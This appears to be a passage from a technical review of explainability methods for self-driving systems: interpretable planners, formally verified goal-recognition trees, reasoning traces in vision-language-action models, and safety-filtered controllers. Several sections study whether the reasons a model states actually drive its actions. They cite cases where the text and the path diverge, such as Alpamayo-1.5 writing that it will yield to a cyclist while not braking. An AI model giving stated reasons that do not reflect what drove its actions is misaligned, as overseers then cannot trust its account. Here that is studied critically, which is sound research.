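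Suppose the car can either pull out in front of the van or wait. The reward for pulling out is −0.1 if the van turns off and −1 if it goes straight on and they collide, so with the probabilities above the average is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.28. If the reward for waiting is −0.4, IGP2 pulls out despite a one-in-five chance of a collision. The −0.1 and −0.4 are invented for this example, but Albrecht and colleagues used −1 both for a collision and for a simulation that ends before the car reaches its goal. A safety assessor can find this value in IGP2's settings and ask why the two outcomes are treated as equally bad, whereas an end-to-end network trained on human driving has no such setting.

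The assessor can also calculate what the search is likely to miss. If one of another driver's possible goals has a probability of 2%, the chance that none of the 30 simulations includes it is 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%.

Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 in four simulated traffic situations, with 100 variations each. At a junction where an approaching vehicle slowed down to turn, IGP2 predicted that the vehicle would have to wait for oncoming traffic, and used the gap. It took 7.24 seconds on average, compared with 9.80 for a version that assumed other vehicles would keep their speed and 12.89 for one that always waited for a clear road. A version that considered only the most probable goal was faster than the full IGP2 in two situations. But when Albrecht's team made a vehicle slow down as if to exit or stop and then accelerate straight on, that version collided in 2–3% of runs, while the full IGP2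 had no collisions.

These tests favour IGP2 because the simulated drivers chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to interpret them, and because a simulated detector gave it 90% confidence in each vehicle's true current manoeuvre. In *GRIT*, Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) ran IGP2's goal recognition on recorded traffic, a harder test, using vehicles that drones had filmed at three junctions and a roundabout. In between 1.0% and 10.1% of samples, depending on the site, it found no plan to the driver's true goal and so gave that goal a probability of zero.

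Readable steps also don't automatically produce an explanation for a passenger. In the 2020 paper, the researchers wrote the explanations of IGP2's decisions themselves, beside pictures of the four situations. Two later papers, *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022) and *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), add separate programs that generate such explanations. The 2023 program, CEMA, ranks causes in simulated traffic.

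### Decision trees for goals

IGP2's planning is too slow to recognize goals in real time and too complex for automated formal verification. Brewitt and colleagues therefore developed GRIT, which recognizes goals with decision trees. Unlike a surrogate tree, a GRIT tree learns from recorded traffic and makes the prediction itself.

GRIT has a tree for each combination of a goal and a way of reaching it, such as going straight on. The inputs include the vehicle's speed, its angle in the lane and whether it is in the correct lane. The likelihood starts at 0.5, and each branch taken multiplies it by a weight. In one tree, being in the correct lane multiplies it by 1.97 and pointing more than 0.05 radians to the left multiplies it by 0.30, which gives about 0.30 (Brewitt's team report 0.291, presumably from unrounded weights). GRIT then combines the likelihoods with how often drivers chose each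 goal in the training data. The sentence "going straight on is unlikely because the vehicle is pointing left, although it is in the correct lane" is a faithful explanation because it restates the calculation.

Brewitt and colleagues compared GRIT with an LSTM, a recurrent neural network. The LSTM was the most accurate method overall. GRIT was about as accurate at two of the four sites and slightly less accurate at the other two. The LSTM may have done better partly because it received each vehicle's full history of movements, while GRIT received a few features. IGP2 was less accurate than both. GRIT was slower than the LSTM but fast enough for real-time use, with an average time of 4.9 milliseconds according to *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022).

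That paper presents OGRIT, a successor to GRIT that can handle hidden areas and takes 26 milliseconds. OGRIT has one tree per type of goal, so the same trees work at different junctions. If a building hides the oncoming lane, a yes-or-no feature records that the speed of oncoming vehicles is unknown, and the tree only uses that speed on branches where the lane is visible. OGRIT was more accurate than GRIT at every site where the two were compared, but the LSTM was again the best overall. To apply OGRIT to a dataset it had not trained on, its developers reduced its inputs to the angle between the vehicle and the goal. It still predicted goals reasonably well, but such a simple tree can't explain much about a driver's behaviour.

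### Proving what a tree will predict

An engineer can translate a small tree into logic and use a solver to check whether a statement holds for every possible input. Checking one statement took Brewitt and colleagues an average of 65 milliseconds per tree. For a T-junction, they proved that a vehicle in the left-turn lane always gets "turn left" as its most probable goal.

The same statement about the lane for going straight on was false. The solver found a counterexample in which a vehicle is 78 metres from its goal and pointing slightly left, with a speed of 0 and an acceleration of −1. GRIT gave going straight on a probability of only 0.2014. Brewitt and colleagues describe the vehicle as slow and decelerating and consider the prediction reasonable. But a vehicle with a speed of 0 can't slow down any further, so the solver may have rejected the statement because of a case that never occurs.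 Brewitt and colleagues then proved a weaker statement, that the probability of going straight on from the correct lane is always above 0.2, a limit that could hardly be higher given the counterexample.

They also checked whether being in the correct lane ever makes a goal less likely when all other features stay the same. It never did in 43 of the 47 trees. In one of the exceptions, a vehicle in the wrong lane for turning was moving slowly, which could be a sign that the driver meant to turn.

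OGRIT uses a solver to check whether its decision trees judge a vehicle waiting at a junction more likely to be turning right when the oncoming lane is hidden. This was the expected result, since hidden traffic would explain the wait. The solver found an exception in which another vehicle was stopped 8.5 metres ahead, which explains the wait just as well. Such failures help engineers see what their expectations left out. The proofs cover the trees but not the perception system, so they offer no assurance when the car misjudges another vehicle's lane.

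### Readable maps inside end-to-end models

Some end-to-end models produce a readable map on the way to their plan. A bird's-eye-view map shows the scene from above, with the road, lane markings and vehicles. An occupancy forecast adds time by giving the probability o(i, t) that a road user will be in cell i of the map t seconds from now. Sadat and colleagues' planner uses such a forecast to calculate the cost of each candidate path. In simplified form, the cost of a path τ is

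C(τ) = w × Σₜ o(τ(t), t) + P(τ)

where τ(t) is the cell that the car would occupy at time t, w is the weight of a possible collision, and P covers everything else, such as discomfort and lost progress. The planner chooses the path with the lowest cost.

Suppose driving on has a P of 0 but takes the car through one cell with an occupancy of 0.05. Stopping avoids that cell but has a P of 4, so its total cost is 4. If w is 100, driving on has a total cost of 5 and the car stops. If w is 60, that total falls to 3 and the car drives on. The map is the same in both cases, so a person can't tell from the map alone which path the planner will choose or why. If they also have the weight and the other cost terms, they can recompute the decision, but the network that produced the forecast remains opaque.

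In other models, a network produces the costs themselves, as a map of how costly it would be to reach each location at each moment. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn count such cost maps among the ways to make driving models interpretable. A high cost on a pedestrian crossing shows that the model will avoid it, but not whether the model is responding to a pedestrian, a red light or something that happened to accompany them in training.

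A map can also be a side output with no effect on the plan.

### Recent designs

TCP, the model that Mirzaie and Rosenhahn modified in 2025, has the same problem with its planned path. One branch predicts the path as a series of points, which a simple controller converts into steering and pedal commands. Another branch predicts commands directly. TCP mixes the two and gives the direct commands more weight in turns. The readable path therefore explains less of the steering in turns, where steering matters most.

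Their training penalty makes the feature maps respond to different locations. It scales each map so that its values sum to at most 1, then takes the highest value across all maps at each location and adds these up. The total is 1 if two equally strong maps respond to the same location and 2 if they respond to different ones. The paper describes training as minimizing this sum, but the formula has a minus sign, so training maximizes it. The penalty makes the maps more distinct, but it does not label what each one represents.

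Mirzaie and Rosenhahn report that their single-camera model completed more of its routes and committed fewer infractions than the leading entries on the CARLA simulator's public leaderboard. Tidier feature maps therefore need not make driving worse, but they correlate only weakly with the steering and may not explain it.

GTRS, the model that Motzkus and Bernhard examined in 2026, has separate scoring heads that can show, for example, that a path was not chosen because of its traffic-light score. But a "car ahead" unit influences the traffic-light head, so a readable score can still have the wrong cause.

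### Does readability cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. A simpler explanation has to be wrong for some inputs, and its users don't know which ones. Rudin also rejects the assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, so there is a fair chance that one is simple.

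Kuznietsov and colleagues are sympathetic to inherently interpretable models. They call the trade-off between performance and transparency "arguably, even non-existent", and write that self-driving cars can't rely entirely on black boxes, which nobody can currently certify as safe.

The main objection to readable models is that they cover only what their designers thought of. Zablocki and colleagues make this point about modular pipelines, whose hand-chosen intermediate representations may not be the best for driving and limit how well the system copes with unforeseen situations. In tests, for example, IGP2 judged some drivers' true goals to be impossible. GRIT's published accuracy understates the problem because Brewitt's team discarded every vehicle that reached none of the goals on their list. The OGRIT paper acknowledges that its goal types may be incomplete, and suggests answering "unknown"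 when every goal has a low likelihood. That would also help IGP2 with a driver looking for a parking space.

Adjusting a readable model to a new place can take work too. For their comparison, Brewitt's team set IGP2's weight for the vehicle's heading to 1,000 at the junctions and 10 at the roundabout. These weights are easy to read, but it isn't obvious why they differ by a factor of 100.

The other reply is that a large model is unreadable in practice, even if it is readable in principle. GRIT limits its trees to a depth of seven, but a tree of that depth can have 128 leaves, and 47 such trees can have 6,016, which is too many for anyone to keep in mind. For GRIT, a reasonable answer is that a person only needs to follow one path to understand one prediction, and a solver can check claims about all the paths. But in a tree with thousands of nodes, like the one Bastani and colleagues extracted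 for a simulated robot, even a single path may be too long to be a useful explanation.

The results for GRIT support Rudin's view for inputs that already have a meaning, which is where she argues it most strongly. GRIT's trees were only slightly less accurate than a neural network, and Brewitt's team could prove properties of the trees that they couldn't prove of the network. The results for images support the narrower claim that a perception network can have a layer of named concepts in the middle with almost no loss of performance. The layers on either side of it stay opaque, and moving the concepts next to the output lowered performance by 11 points.

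None of these studies compares a fully interpretable driving system with an end-to-end model on the same roads. IGP2 and GRIT both start from the positions and speeds of other vehicles, which in a real car would come from a neural network. If that network missed a van, IGP2's explanation would still be faithful to how it made its decision, but it would leave out the van.

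## Explanations in words: captions and reasoning traces

IGP2's explanations can be faithful because the planner computes its choice from the same goals and rewards the explanations cite. Many driving networks instead output a sentence such as "stopping because the light is red", which reads the same whether or not the light affected the stop. How much we can trust the sentence depends on how the system connects it to the action. In some systems, a second network captions a decision the driving network has already made. In others, one network predicts an action and a reason in parallel. A VLA such as Alpamayo writes its reason first, then computes a path from both the text and the images.

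### Captions for a finished decision

In 2018 Kim and colleagues released BDD-X, a dataset that adds a written explanation of each manoeuvre to driving videos from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. They used it to train the captioner discussed earlier, whose attention is aligned with the driving network's.

A faithful caption must name whatever in those parts affected the controls, and aligned attention doesn't ensure this. Suppose the red light and the van's brake lights fall in the same highlighted area, and the driving network responds only to the brake lights. The caption "because the light is red" would still fit the aligned attention. It would also score well if the person who explained the recording mentioned the light, because the explanations in BDD-X are about human drivers. An engineer could test the captioner by retraining only the driving network to ignore traffic lights. If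 the captions still mentioned the light, they would be describing the scene rather than what the network responded to.

A later benchmark, MD-NEX Outdoor Driving, combines BDD-X clips with nuScenes and Waymo recordings. Patapati and colleagues report that their model, XYZ-Drive, succeeded in 95% of its test episodes. But they left out the BDD-X clips so that every episode had all the inputs the model needs, and they scored only the driving, so the result is no evidence about the model's explanations.

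### Actions and reasons side by side

BDD-OIA, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces free text with the fixed lists of four actions and 21 reasons mentioned earlier. It contains 22,835 five-second videos, with labels for the last frame of each. Because the lists are fixed, a program can score the reasons directly.

Hosseini Azad and colleagues compared nine methods on BDD-OIA, and their own 2026 network had the highest F1 score for reasons, 0.551, compared with 0.422 for the network by Xu's team. The older network scored slightly higher for actions, 0.734 against 0.710. When the 21 reasons are weighted equally, the new network's score for reasons falls to 0.384 because it does badly on rare ones. It scored 0.795 for "traffic light" as a reason to stop but only 0.114 for a rider in the way, which appears in 233 images.

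A predicted reason is faithful, and not just plausible, only if the action depends on what the reason names. In the network by Hosseini Azad's team, the action instead influences the reason, because the part that predicts reasons receives the action probabilities as an input. When the probability of stopping is high, that part can select something in the image that would justify a stop. When the team supplied the correct action instead of the predicted one, the score for reasons rose to 0.607. They conclude that knowing the decision helps to explain it, but the correct action also narrows the choice of reasons, because only 33 of the 84 possible action-reason pairs count as valid.

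A concept bottleneck reverses the order by computing the action from the named items. In the same comparison, a bottleneck model scored 0.661 for actions and 0.412 for reasons. A version with extra unlabelled concepts scored 0.704 and 0.522, but those concepts let information reach the action without passing through any named reason.

Patapati and colleagues argue that mismatches between a model's action and its rationale disappear if the model produces both in the same forward pass. XYZ-Drive does this with two output positions, "act" for steering and speed and "reason" for the text. But two outputs can use the same internal values differently, so the steering might depend on the van while the text mentions the light. The training loss they give for XYZ-Drive has terms for the controls, smoothness and collisions but none for the text, so it does not penalize a mismatch.

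### Chain-of-causation traces

NVIDIA calls the text that Alpamayo writes before producing a path a chain of causation. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an action, a target and a reason. In "slow down for the van because it is braking", the action is slowing down, the target is the van, and the reason is that the van is braking.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train such models in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded drives with reasoning attached, so its trace, like a BDD-X caption, starts as an imitation of an account of someone else's driving. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own traces and paths, and the training program rewards the better ones. Alpamayo's developers reward accurate paths,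 traces that a separate vision-language model judges to match the reference reasoning, and traces that pass simple checks for agreement with the action.

Such a check might classify each path as "slows", "keeps speed" or "accelerates" and compare that label with the verb in the trace. A path on which the speed falls from 10 to 3 metres per second would match both "slow down for the van because it is braking" and "slow down because the light is red". The check therefore tests the stated action but not the stated reason, which is what makes the trace an explanation.

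Reasoning traces can be poor guides even to the model's own action. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, took every trace that described a move to the left or right and checked on which side the path ended. For AutoVLA, a VLA that outputs its path as a series of action tokens, the path matched the trace in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. The match was about what chance would produce for Alpamayo-1.5 (71 of 155 scenes) and Alpamayo-R1 (59 of 121).

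The result for Alpamayo may look worse than it is. Its traces often describe a "nudge" around an obstacle, which may move the car sideways by a metre or less, and a bend in the road can easily move it further. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 96 metres in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans ahead, so a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre takes it about 4.6 metres to one side of its original heading. Measuring the endpoint relative to the lane would separate the nudge from the bend.

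### Agreement without influence

Suppose a VLA writes "stop because the light is red" in every scene with a red light and plans a path that stops each time, so the text and the path always agree. If an engineer then replaces each trace with "continue because the light is green" and every path still stops, the text and the path both depended on the light in the image, but the path did not depend on the text.

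Foutter and colleagues state this formally. They check five pairs for consistency: the image and the scene description, the description and the justification, the justification and the named manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path. They prove that a model whose path comes from its trace would pass all five checks, so an inconsistency is evidence against faithfulness. They also prove that passing the checks doesn't guarantee that the path came from the trace.

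Their experiments also show that agreement can rise even when training doesn't reward it. They trained several versions of a planner and tested them on about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany. After supervised fine-tuning, 27.7% of outputs passed all five checks. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only accurate paths raised this to 43.4%, probably because more accurate paths fit the scene better, and so also fit a text about the same scene.

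They then added a reward from Pinocchio, a smaller model they had trained to judge the five pairs. The share passing all checks rose to 61.4%, while the average path error increased from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, labelled Pinocchio's training examples and also judged the final outputs, so some of the gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences. Rewarding agreement may make the path follow the text, or it may make the text a better description of a path the model would have chosen anyway.

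Their formal definition of faithfulness lets the scene influence the path only through the trace. Hardly any useful driving model could meet it, because a trace like "follow the lane and slow down" doesn't contain the positions of the kerb and the van. A more reasonable requirement is that the trace determines the manoeuvre and names a cause that actually affects it, while the images supply the geometry.

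### Editing the trace

One way to test whether reasoning matters is to train models with and without it. According to Manalu and colleagues, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) did this and found that planning stayed strong without generated reasoning, or even without images, but got worse without the facts given as text in the prompt. The paper proposes that reasoning is a by-product of planning rather than a cause. But comparing separately trained models can't show whether a given model uses the trace it has just written. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, therefore calls for tests that change the trace and check whether the path changes predictably.

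Manalu and colleagues ran such a test on four VLAs. They kept the images fixed, replaced the model's own trace with an edited one and let the model compute a new path. Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

Δ = d(edited trace) − d(paraphrase)

where d is the average distance between the new path and the one from the original trace. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres, from the DriveLM dataset for ORION and from NVIDIA's own driving data for the other models.

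| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text deleted | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten as a different one | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated with a template | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blanked (nothing subtracted) | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

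For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of normal text mattered more than its content. AutoVLA's path moved much further when its reasoning was removed than when the reasoning was changed to recommend something else. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text, possibly because its planner receives only an internal vector that the language model produces alongside the text, not the text itself.

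All three changes of meaning moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by about half a metre or more, but deleting the text moved it no further than a paraphrase did. The model apparently doesn't need the trace to arrive at its usual path, but a wrong trace can move it off that path. The images may already contain whatever the correct trace would add, so one source may be enough, as with the imaginary network that brakes for either the light or the van.

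Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because the largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5 was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That standard is harsh because blanking removes the road as well as the reason for braking. The same edit moved the end of the path 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did, enough to put a car on the wrong side of a stop line. A more serious limitation is that the measure records how far the path moved but not in which direction, so a car that sped up after its trace changed to "stop" would count as responding to the text.

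Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result for Alpamayo-1.5 in *CausalDriveBench*. Giving the model contradictory rationales did not change its path. However, they tested only one scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues averaged over 349 driving events. Both results can be correct if the trace matters in some scenes and not in others, but the average is better evidence about the model as a whole.

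Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing, while Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model they compared it with, answered 70.6% correctly. Part of the gap may be due to formatting, because answers that the scoring program could not parse counted as wrong. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the paths (r = −0.1). Chembu and colleagues infer that language and planning are decoupled, but a comparison between models can't show whether the text influences the path within a given model.

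### Changing the scene instead

Editing the trace tests whether the path follows the text, while editing the image can show whether the text follows the scene. Panda and colleagues had erased each detected object in turn from Alpamayo 1's view. Manalu and colleagues instead erased the object that a model's trace had named as its reason. The new traces consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, which is encouraging, but the new path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's trace changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same.

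Foutter and colleagues added hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to images of 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but both were appropriate, with the right reason given in the text, in only 4.6%. For the planner trained with Pinocchio, that joint figure was 7.6%. They present this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but in 66 scenes it means about five successes rather than three.

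In one of these scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes a hazard that is missing from a model's internal representation from one that is present but has no effect on the action. Alpamayo-1.5's text mentioned the cyclist, so the information had reached the language model, and the failure occurred somewhere between the language model and the path.

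### Reasoning in fog

A trace could still be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't control the path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this on Alpamayo-R1, a product of their employer, NVIDIA. They disturbed the camera images from 1,996 driving scenarios in eight ways: four strengths of random noise, two strengths of fog, darkening and brightening. For each disturbed image, they compared the trace and the path with those from the clean image.

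The trace changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. The path deviated by 21.8 metres on average when the trace changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. In one typical failure, the trace changed from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to continuing because nothing needed attention. The disturbed traces were worded as confidently as the clean ones.

The path moves less at each point than these deviations suggest. By the paper's formula, the deviation is the square root of the sum of squared distances at all 64 points of the path, so a path shifted by 1 metre everywhere has a deviation of 8 metres. A deviation of 21.8 metres corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 metres at each point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. Priyadershi and Frtunikj count a deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and write that it could carry a car across several lanes, but by their formula 5 metres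 corresponds to a shift of about 0.6 metres at each point.

The ratio between the two groups holds after this correction, but random sampling may inflate it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run so that any difference would come from the disturbed image. Alpamayo uses random numbers to write the trace and then to create the noise from which it builds the path. If the trace changes length, the path may start from different noise and would then differ even if the text had no effect on it. An unchanged trace leaves the noise the same. This could also help explain why darkening the images changed 39% of the traces but raised the average error against the real path by only 5 centimetres. Resetting the seed again just before Alpamayo builds the path would show whether sampling inflates the ratio.

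A changed trace worked best as an alarm when the disturbance was mild. With the weakest noise, it caught 78.7% of the deviations above 5 metres and gave a false alarm in 4.1% of the other cases. With the strongest noise, it caught only 63.3%, and the false alarm rate rose to 27.1%. A car on the road has no clean version of a foggy image for comparison, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing traces from one moment to the next, but they have not yet tested this.

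They also cut Alpamayo-R1's trace off after one token, which raised the average path error from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. Writing the trace therefore seems to help the model drive, which Foutter and colleagues call functional reasoning. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, however, and the benefit might come from the extra computation that accompanies any text. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that ruling this out would require a test with meaningless text of the same length. Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test. Deleting Alpamayo-R1's trace moved its path by 0.22 metres more than a paraphrase did, but meaningless filler moved it by only 0.03. This suggests that much of the trace's effect comes from the presence of text rather than its meaning, although Manalu's team measured how far the path moved and not whether it got worse.

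### Ante-hoc by timing

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues classify chain-of-causation traces as ante-hoc because the model emits them as part of its normal output. The model does produce the trace before the path, but the images and the car's recent motion may already determine the manoeuvre before the trace begins. The trace would then be an account of a decision already made, much like a caption.

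Kuznietsov and colleagues confine ante-hoc explanation to symbolic and mixed models. "Sub-symbolic" is a safer label for a VLA than "mixed". Although its words are symbols, the edited traces show that its path often doesn't follow from them in the way that a rule-based planner's action follows from the rule that fired. The scope is local and the medium is text. The mode is closest to importance, since a trace singles out one cause, though it gives no score and leaves out other causes.

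The stage should be reported with a test result for each trained version of a model. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share an architecture, and according to Manalu and colleagues they differ only in that Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. A decision taken from another scene moved Alpamayo-1.5's path almost seven times as far as Alpamayo-R1's. The additional training may have made the path depend more on the text without making the text describe the scene more accurately. An annotator working with Foutter's team compared the two stages of Alpamayo's training on 200 samples and found that reinforcement learning often improved the path even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

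## Explaining controllers

A VLA such as Alpamayo outputs a path, and another program must convert it into steering, throttle and braking. This is control in the narrow sense. Kuznietsov and colleagues distinguish path tracking, where the car only has to reach the planned line and stay on it, from trajectory tracking, where it also has to match the planned position, heading and speed at each moment.

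Suppose the car is approaching the stopped van, and the planned trajectory gives its speed at a certain moment as 6 metres per second. If the car is doing 7, the controller brakes. It receives no data about the light or the van, so it brakes only because the car is going faster than planned. An engineer can learn from an explanation of the controller why the car braked this hard or drifted off its line, but has to examine the planner to learn why the car was stopping.

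### Where control begins

A network that steers from camera images has no planned path to follow, so it has to locate the road and choose a course as well as a steering angle. Explaining the angle means explaining perception and planning too, so Kuznietsov and colleagues put five papers on steering, braking or control, including the one by Cultrera's team, under end-to-end models.

A system called a controller can also do planning. *Multi-Abstractive Neural Controller* (Li, Gilitschenski et al., 2023) describes a network in which a camera image determines when a behaviour planner switches between discrete states. The planner then sets the parameters of movement primitives, which are adjustable patterns of motion, and these produce the controls. The paper reports improved explainability, but the discrete states explain the choice of behaviour, which is planning rather than control.

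The narrow definition would exclude even the experiments in the two papers that the review lists under control. One paper tests cruise control, which uses a desired speed and the gap to the car ahead instead of a path. The other tests a controller that must hold a simulated vehicle in place while random forces push it. Both experiments are closer to control than to end-to-end driving because neither controller has to interpret images.

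### Limiting what the network can do

Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainability in Modular Autonomous Vehicle Software*, combine a neural controller with a control barrier function, which determines which actions are safe at each moment. An engineer writes a function h(x) of the car's state x that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the limit. In its usual form, the barrier condition allows only actions for which

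dh/dt ≥ −γh(x)

where γ is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If the margin starts positive and the condition always holds, it never becomes negative.

Suppose the engineer wants the car to stay at least two seconds behind the van. The margin is h = d − 2v, where d is the gap in metres and v is the car's speed in m/s. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 32 metres behind a van travelling at 12 m/s, the margin is 2 metres. The gap shrinks by 3 metres per second, and an acceleration of a changes 2v by 2a per second, so dh/dt = −3 − 2a. With γ = 0.5, the condition becomes −3 − 2a ≥ −1, or a ≤ −1, so the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more. If it can brake at up to 6 m/s², the safe set of accelerations runs from −6 to −1 m/s².

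Now suppose the network requests −0.4, which is too little braking. A quadratic program, an optimization with a squared objective and linear limits, finds the safe action nearest to the request:

minimize (a − (−0.4))² subject to −6 ≤ a ≤ −1

The answer is −1, so the car brakes at 1 m/s². If the network had requested −3, the filter would have left the request unchanged.

An investigator who has the gap and the two speeds can recompute this correction, so the filter faithfully explains its own part of the decision. But it doesn't explain why the network output so little braking. The filter would output −1 whether the network gave too little weight to the van's speed or was trained on few gaps of this size.

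The correction also depends on the measurements. If perception overestimates the gap by 4 metres, the margin appears to be 6 metres and the limit rises from −1 to 0. The request for −0.4 then passes, and the log shows no correction.

"Safe" here means only that an action meets the condition the engineer wrote. If the van in the example had already stopped, the condition would require braking at 7 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, and the quadratic program would have no solution. Yet full braking would stop the car about 13 metres behind the van without breaking the two-second rule. A real system needs a fallback for such cases, and its explanations must cover the fallback too.

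When the controller outputs both steering and acceleration, "nearest" depends on the units. If the program measures steering in radians, a steering change of 0.1 radians counts the same as an acceleration change of 0.1 m/s², although the steering change may affect the car far more. The engineer can weight the two differently, but the explanation then depends on the weights.

### Training with the filter in place

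The nearest safe action can be a poor choice over a longer period. Zheng and colleagues tested this in a 20-second cruise-control simulation, in which the car should have settled at 16 metres per second, the speed of the car ahead. Adding the filter to a finished network worsened its long-term performance. They therefore trained two more controllers with the safety step included, so that the network could adapt to it. One used the quadratic program and the other used a gauge map.

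A gauge map stretches or shrinks the network's whole output range to fit the safe set. In the braking example, the middle of the safe set is −3.5 and each end is 2.5 away. If the network outputs a number z between −1 and 1, the acceleration is

a = −3.5 + 2.5z

so every output is safe. With several controls, the map keeps the direction from the centre and the proportion of the distance to the edge.

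Both controllers performed about as well as model predictive control (MPC), a standard method that repeatedly optimizes the car's actions over a short future period and carries out the first one, and they needed much less computation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training with the safety step makes the controller's explanations more complete without making them harder to understand. They define completeness as how accurately an explanation describes a system's operation, but then treat good long-term driving as evidence of it, even though better driving doesn't make the description of the controller more accurate.

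The training may even make the network's output harder to interpret. The quadratic program changes requests for −0.4 and +2 m/s² to the same −1 m/s², so a training objective based on the car's motion doesn't favor either request. The size of a correction is then a poor measure of how badly the network misjudged the situation. With the gauge map, the acceleration that an output produces depends on the safe set. An output of 0.4 produces −2.5 m/s² behind the van, but only −0.4 m/s² on an open road where the safe set runs from −6 to 2 m/s². Adding the filter after training results in the worst driving in this test, but gives the clearest record of what the network would have done alone.

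Kuznietsov and colleagues classify the method as mixed, inherent and local. "Inherent" suits the filter, but adding the filter does not make the network that feeds it any easier to interpret.

### A barrier learned from data

An engineer can also train a network to represent the barrier. *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions* (2022) uses a small network with one layer of 256 units. One experiment, in the racing simulator TORCS, comes close to control in the narrow sense. The car drives at 20 metres per second, and the barrier depends on its errors in angle and distance. The barrier had a violation rate of 8.86%, so it can't guarantee safety.

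In simpler vehicle models, the neural controller kept the car inside the learned barrier, but MPC and the Stanley controller, a classical steering method, did not. Those two may still be as safe, since a barrier fitted to one controller's behaviour may exclude good paths that another would take.

The learned barrier is more useful for visualizing the controller's behavior. Because it depends on only two errors, an engineer can plot it as a surface and see the region in which the controller should keep the car. The boundary also shows where to train the controller further, and the paper uses states from this region as starting points for more reinforcement learning.

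### Clustering a controller's responses

The other control paper in the review, *A Deep Learning based Explainable Control System for Reconfigurable Networks* (Dassanayake, Anjum et al., 2022), looks for patterns in a controller's recorded signals. In the system it studies, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning generates the force that holds the vehicle in position against random forces.

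They record three signals: the disturbing force, the vehicle's position and the network's response. They average each signal over windows of 32 points and replace each average with a letter from a (lowest) to f (highest). Next, they look for repeated sequences of letters in the network's response and count how often each letter changes to each other letter. They then convert these counts into a single score, meant to be high for a steady signal and low for an abrupt one. They score the disturbance and position in the same way at the same moments, so each episode becomes a point with three coordinates. They group these points into three clusters. The table gives the average scores.

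| Share of episodes | Disturbance | Position | Network's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 43.58% | −1.23 | 7.75 | 4.12 |
| 32.86% | 2.71 | 7.54 | 5.12 |
| 23.55% | 0.53 | 0.75 | 5.02 |

In the first cluster, the disturbance was rough, but the network responded more strongly and the vehicle stayed steady. In the second, the disturbance was milder and needed less response. The third is the most interesting for an engineer because the vehicle moved about most under disturbances of medium strength. Dassanayake and colleagues interpret the clusters as three strategies. At most, the clusters show which conditions and responses tend to occur together, not how the network computes a response.

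Even this description is uncertain, because the paper labels the groups inconsistently. By the cluster averages, 44% of the episodes were harsh, 33% mild and 24% moderate. The abstract calls these groups moderate, harsh and mild, in that order, and a later passage calls them harsh, moderate and mild. The score is also ambiguous. It is supposed to separate steadiness from movement, but a signal that stays at the lowest level and one that jumps from the lowest level to the highest both score 2.77.

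Dassanayake and colleagues also claim that the network predicts the random forces, but their simulation draws a new force from a normal distribution at every step. If the draws are independent, as the description suggests, past forces contain no information about the next one. A network could learn how large the forces usually are, but the bell shape they found in the clusters could come from the simulation itself.

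The paper refers readers to a 2019 publication for the network's design. Kuznietsov and colleagues object that the missing specifications make the claims hard to reproduce or generalize. They classify the clustering as a surrogate, but it can't predict how the network would respond to a new force, so nobody can measure its fidelity as they would a decision tree's.

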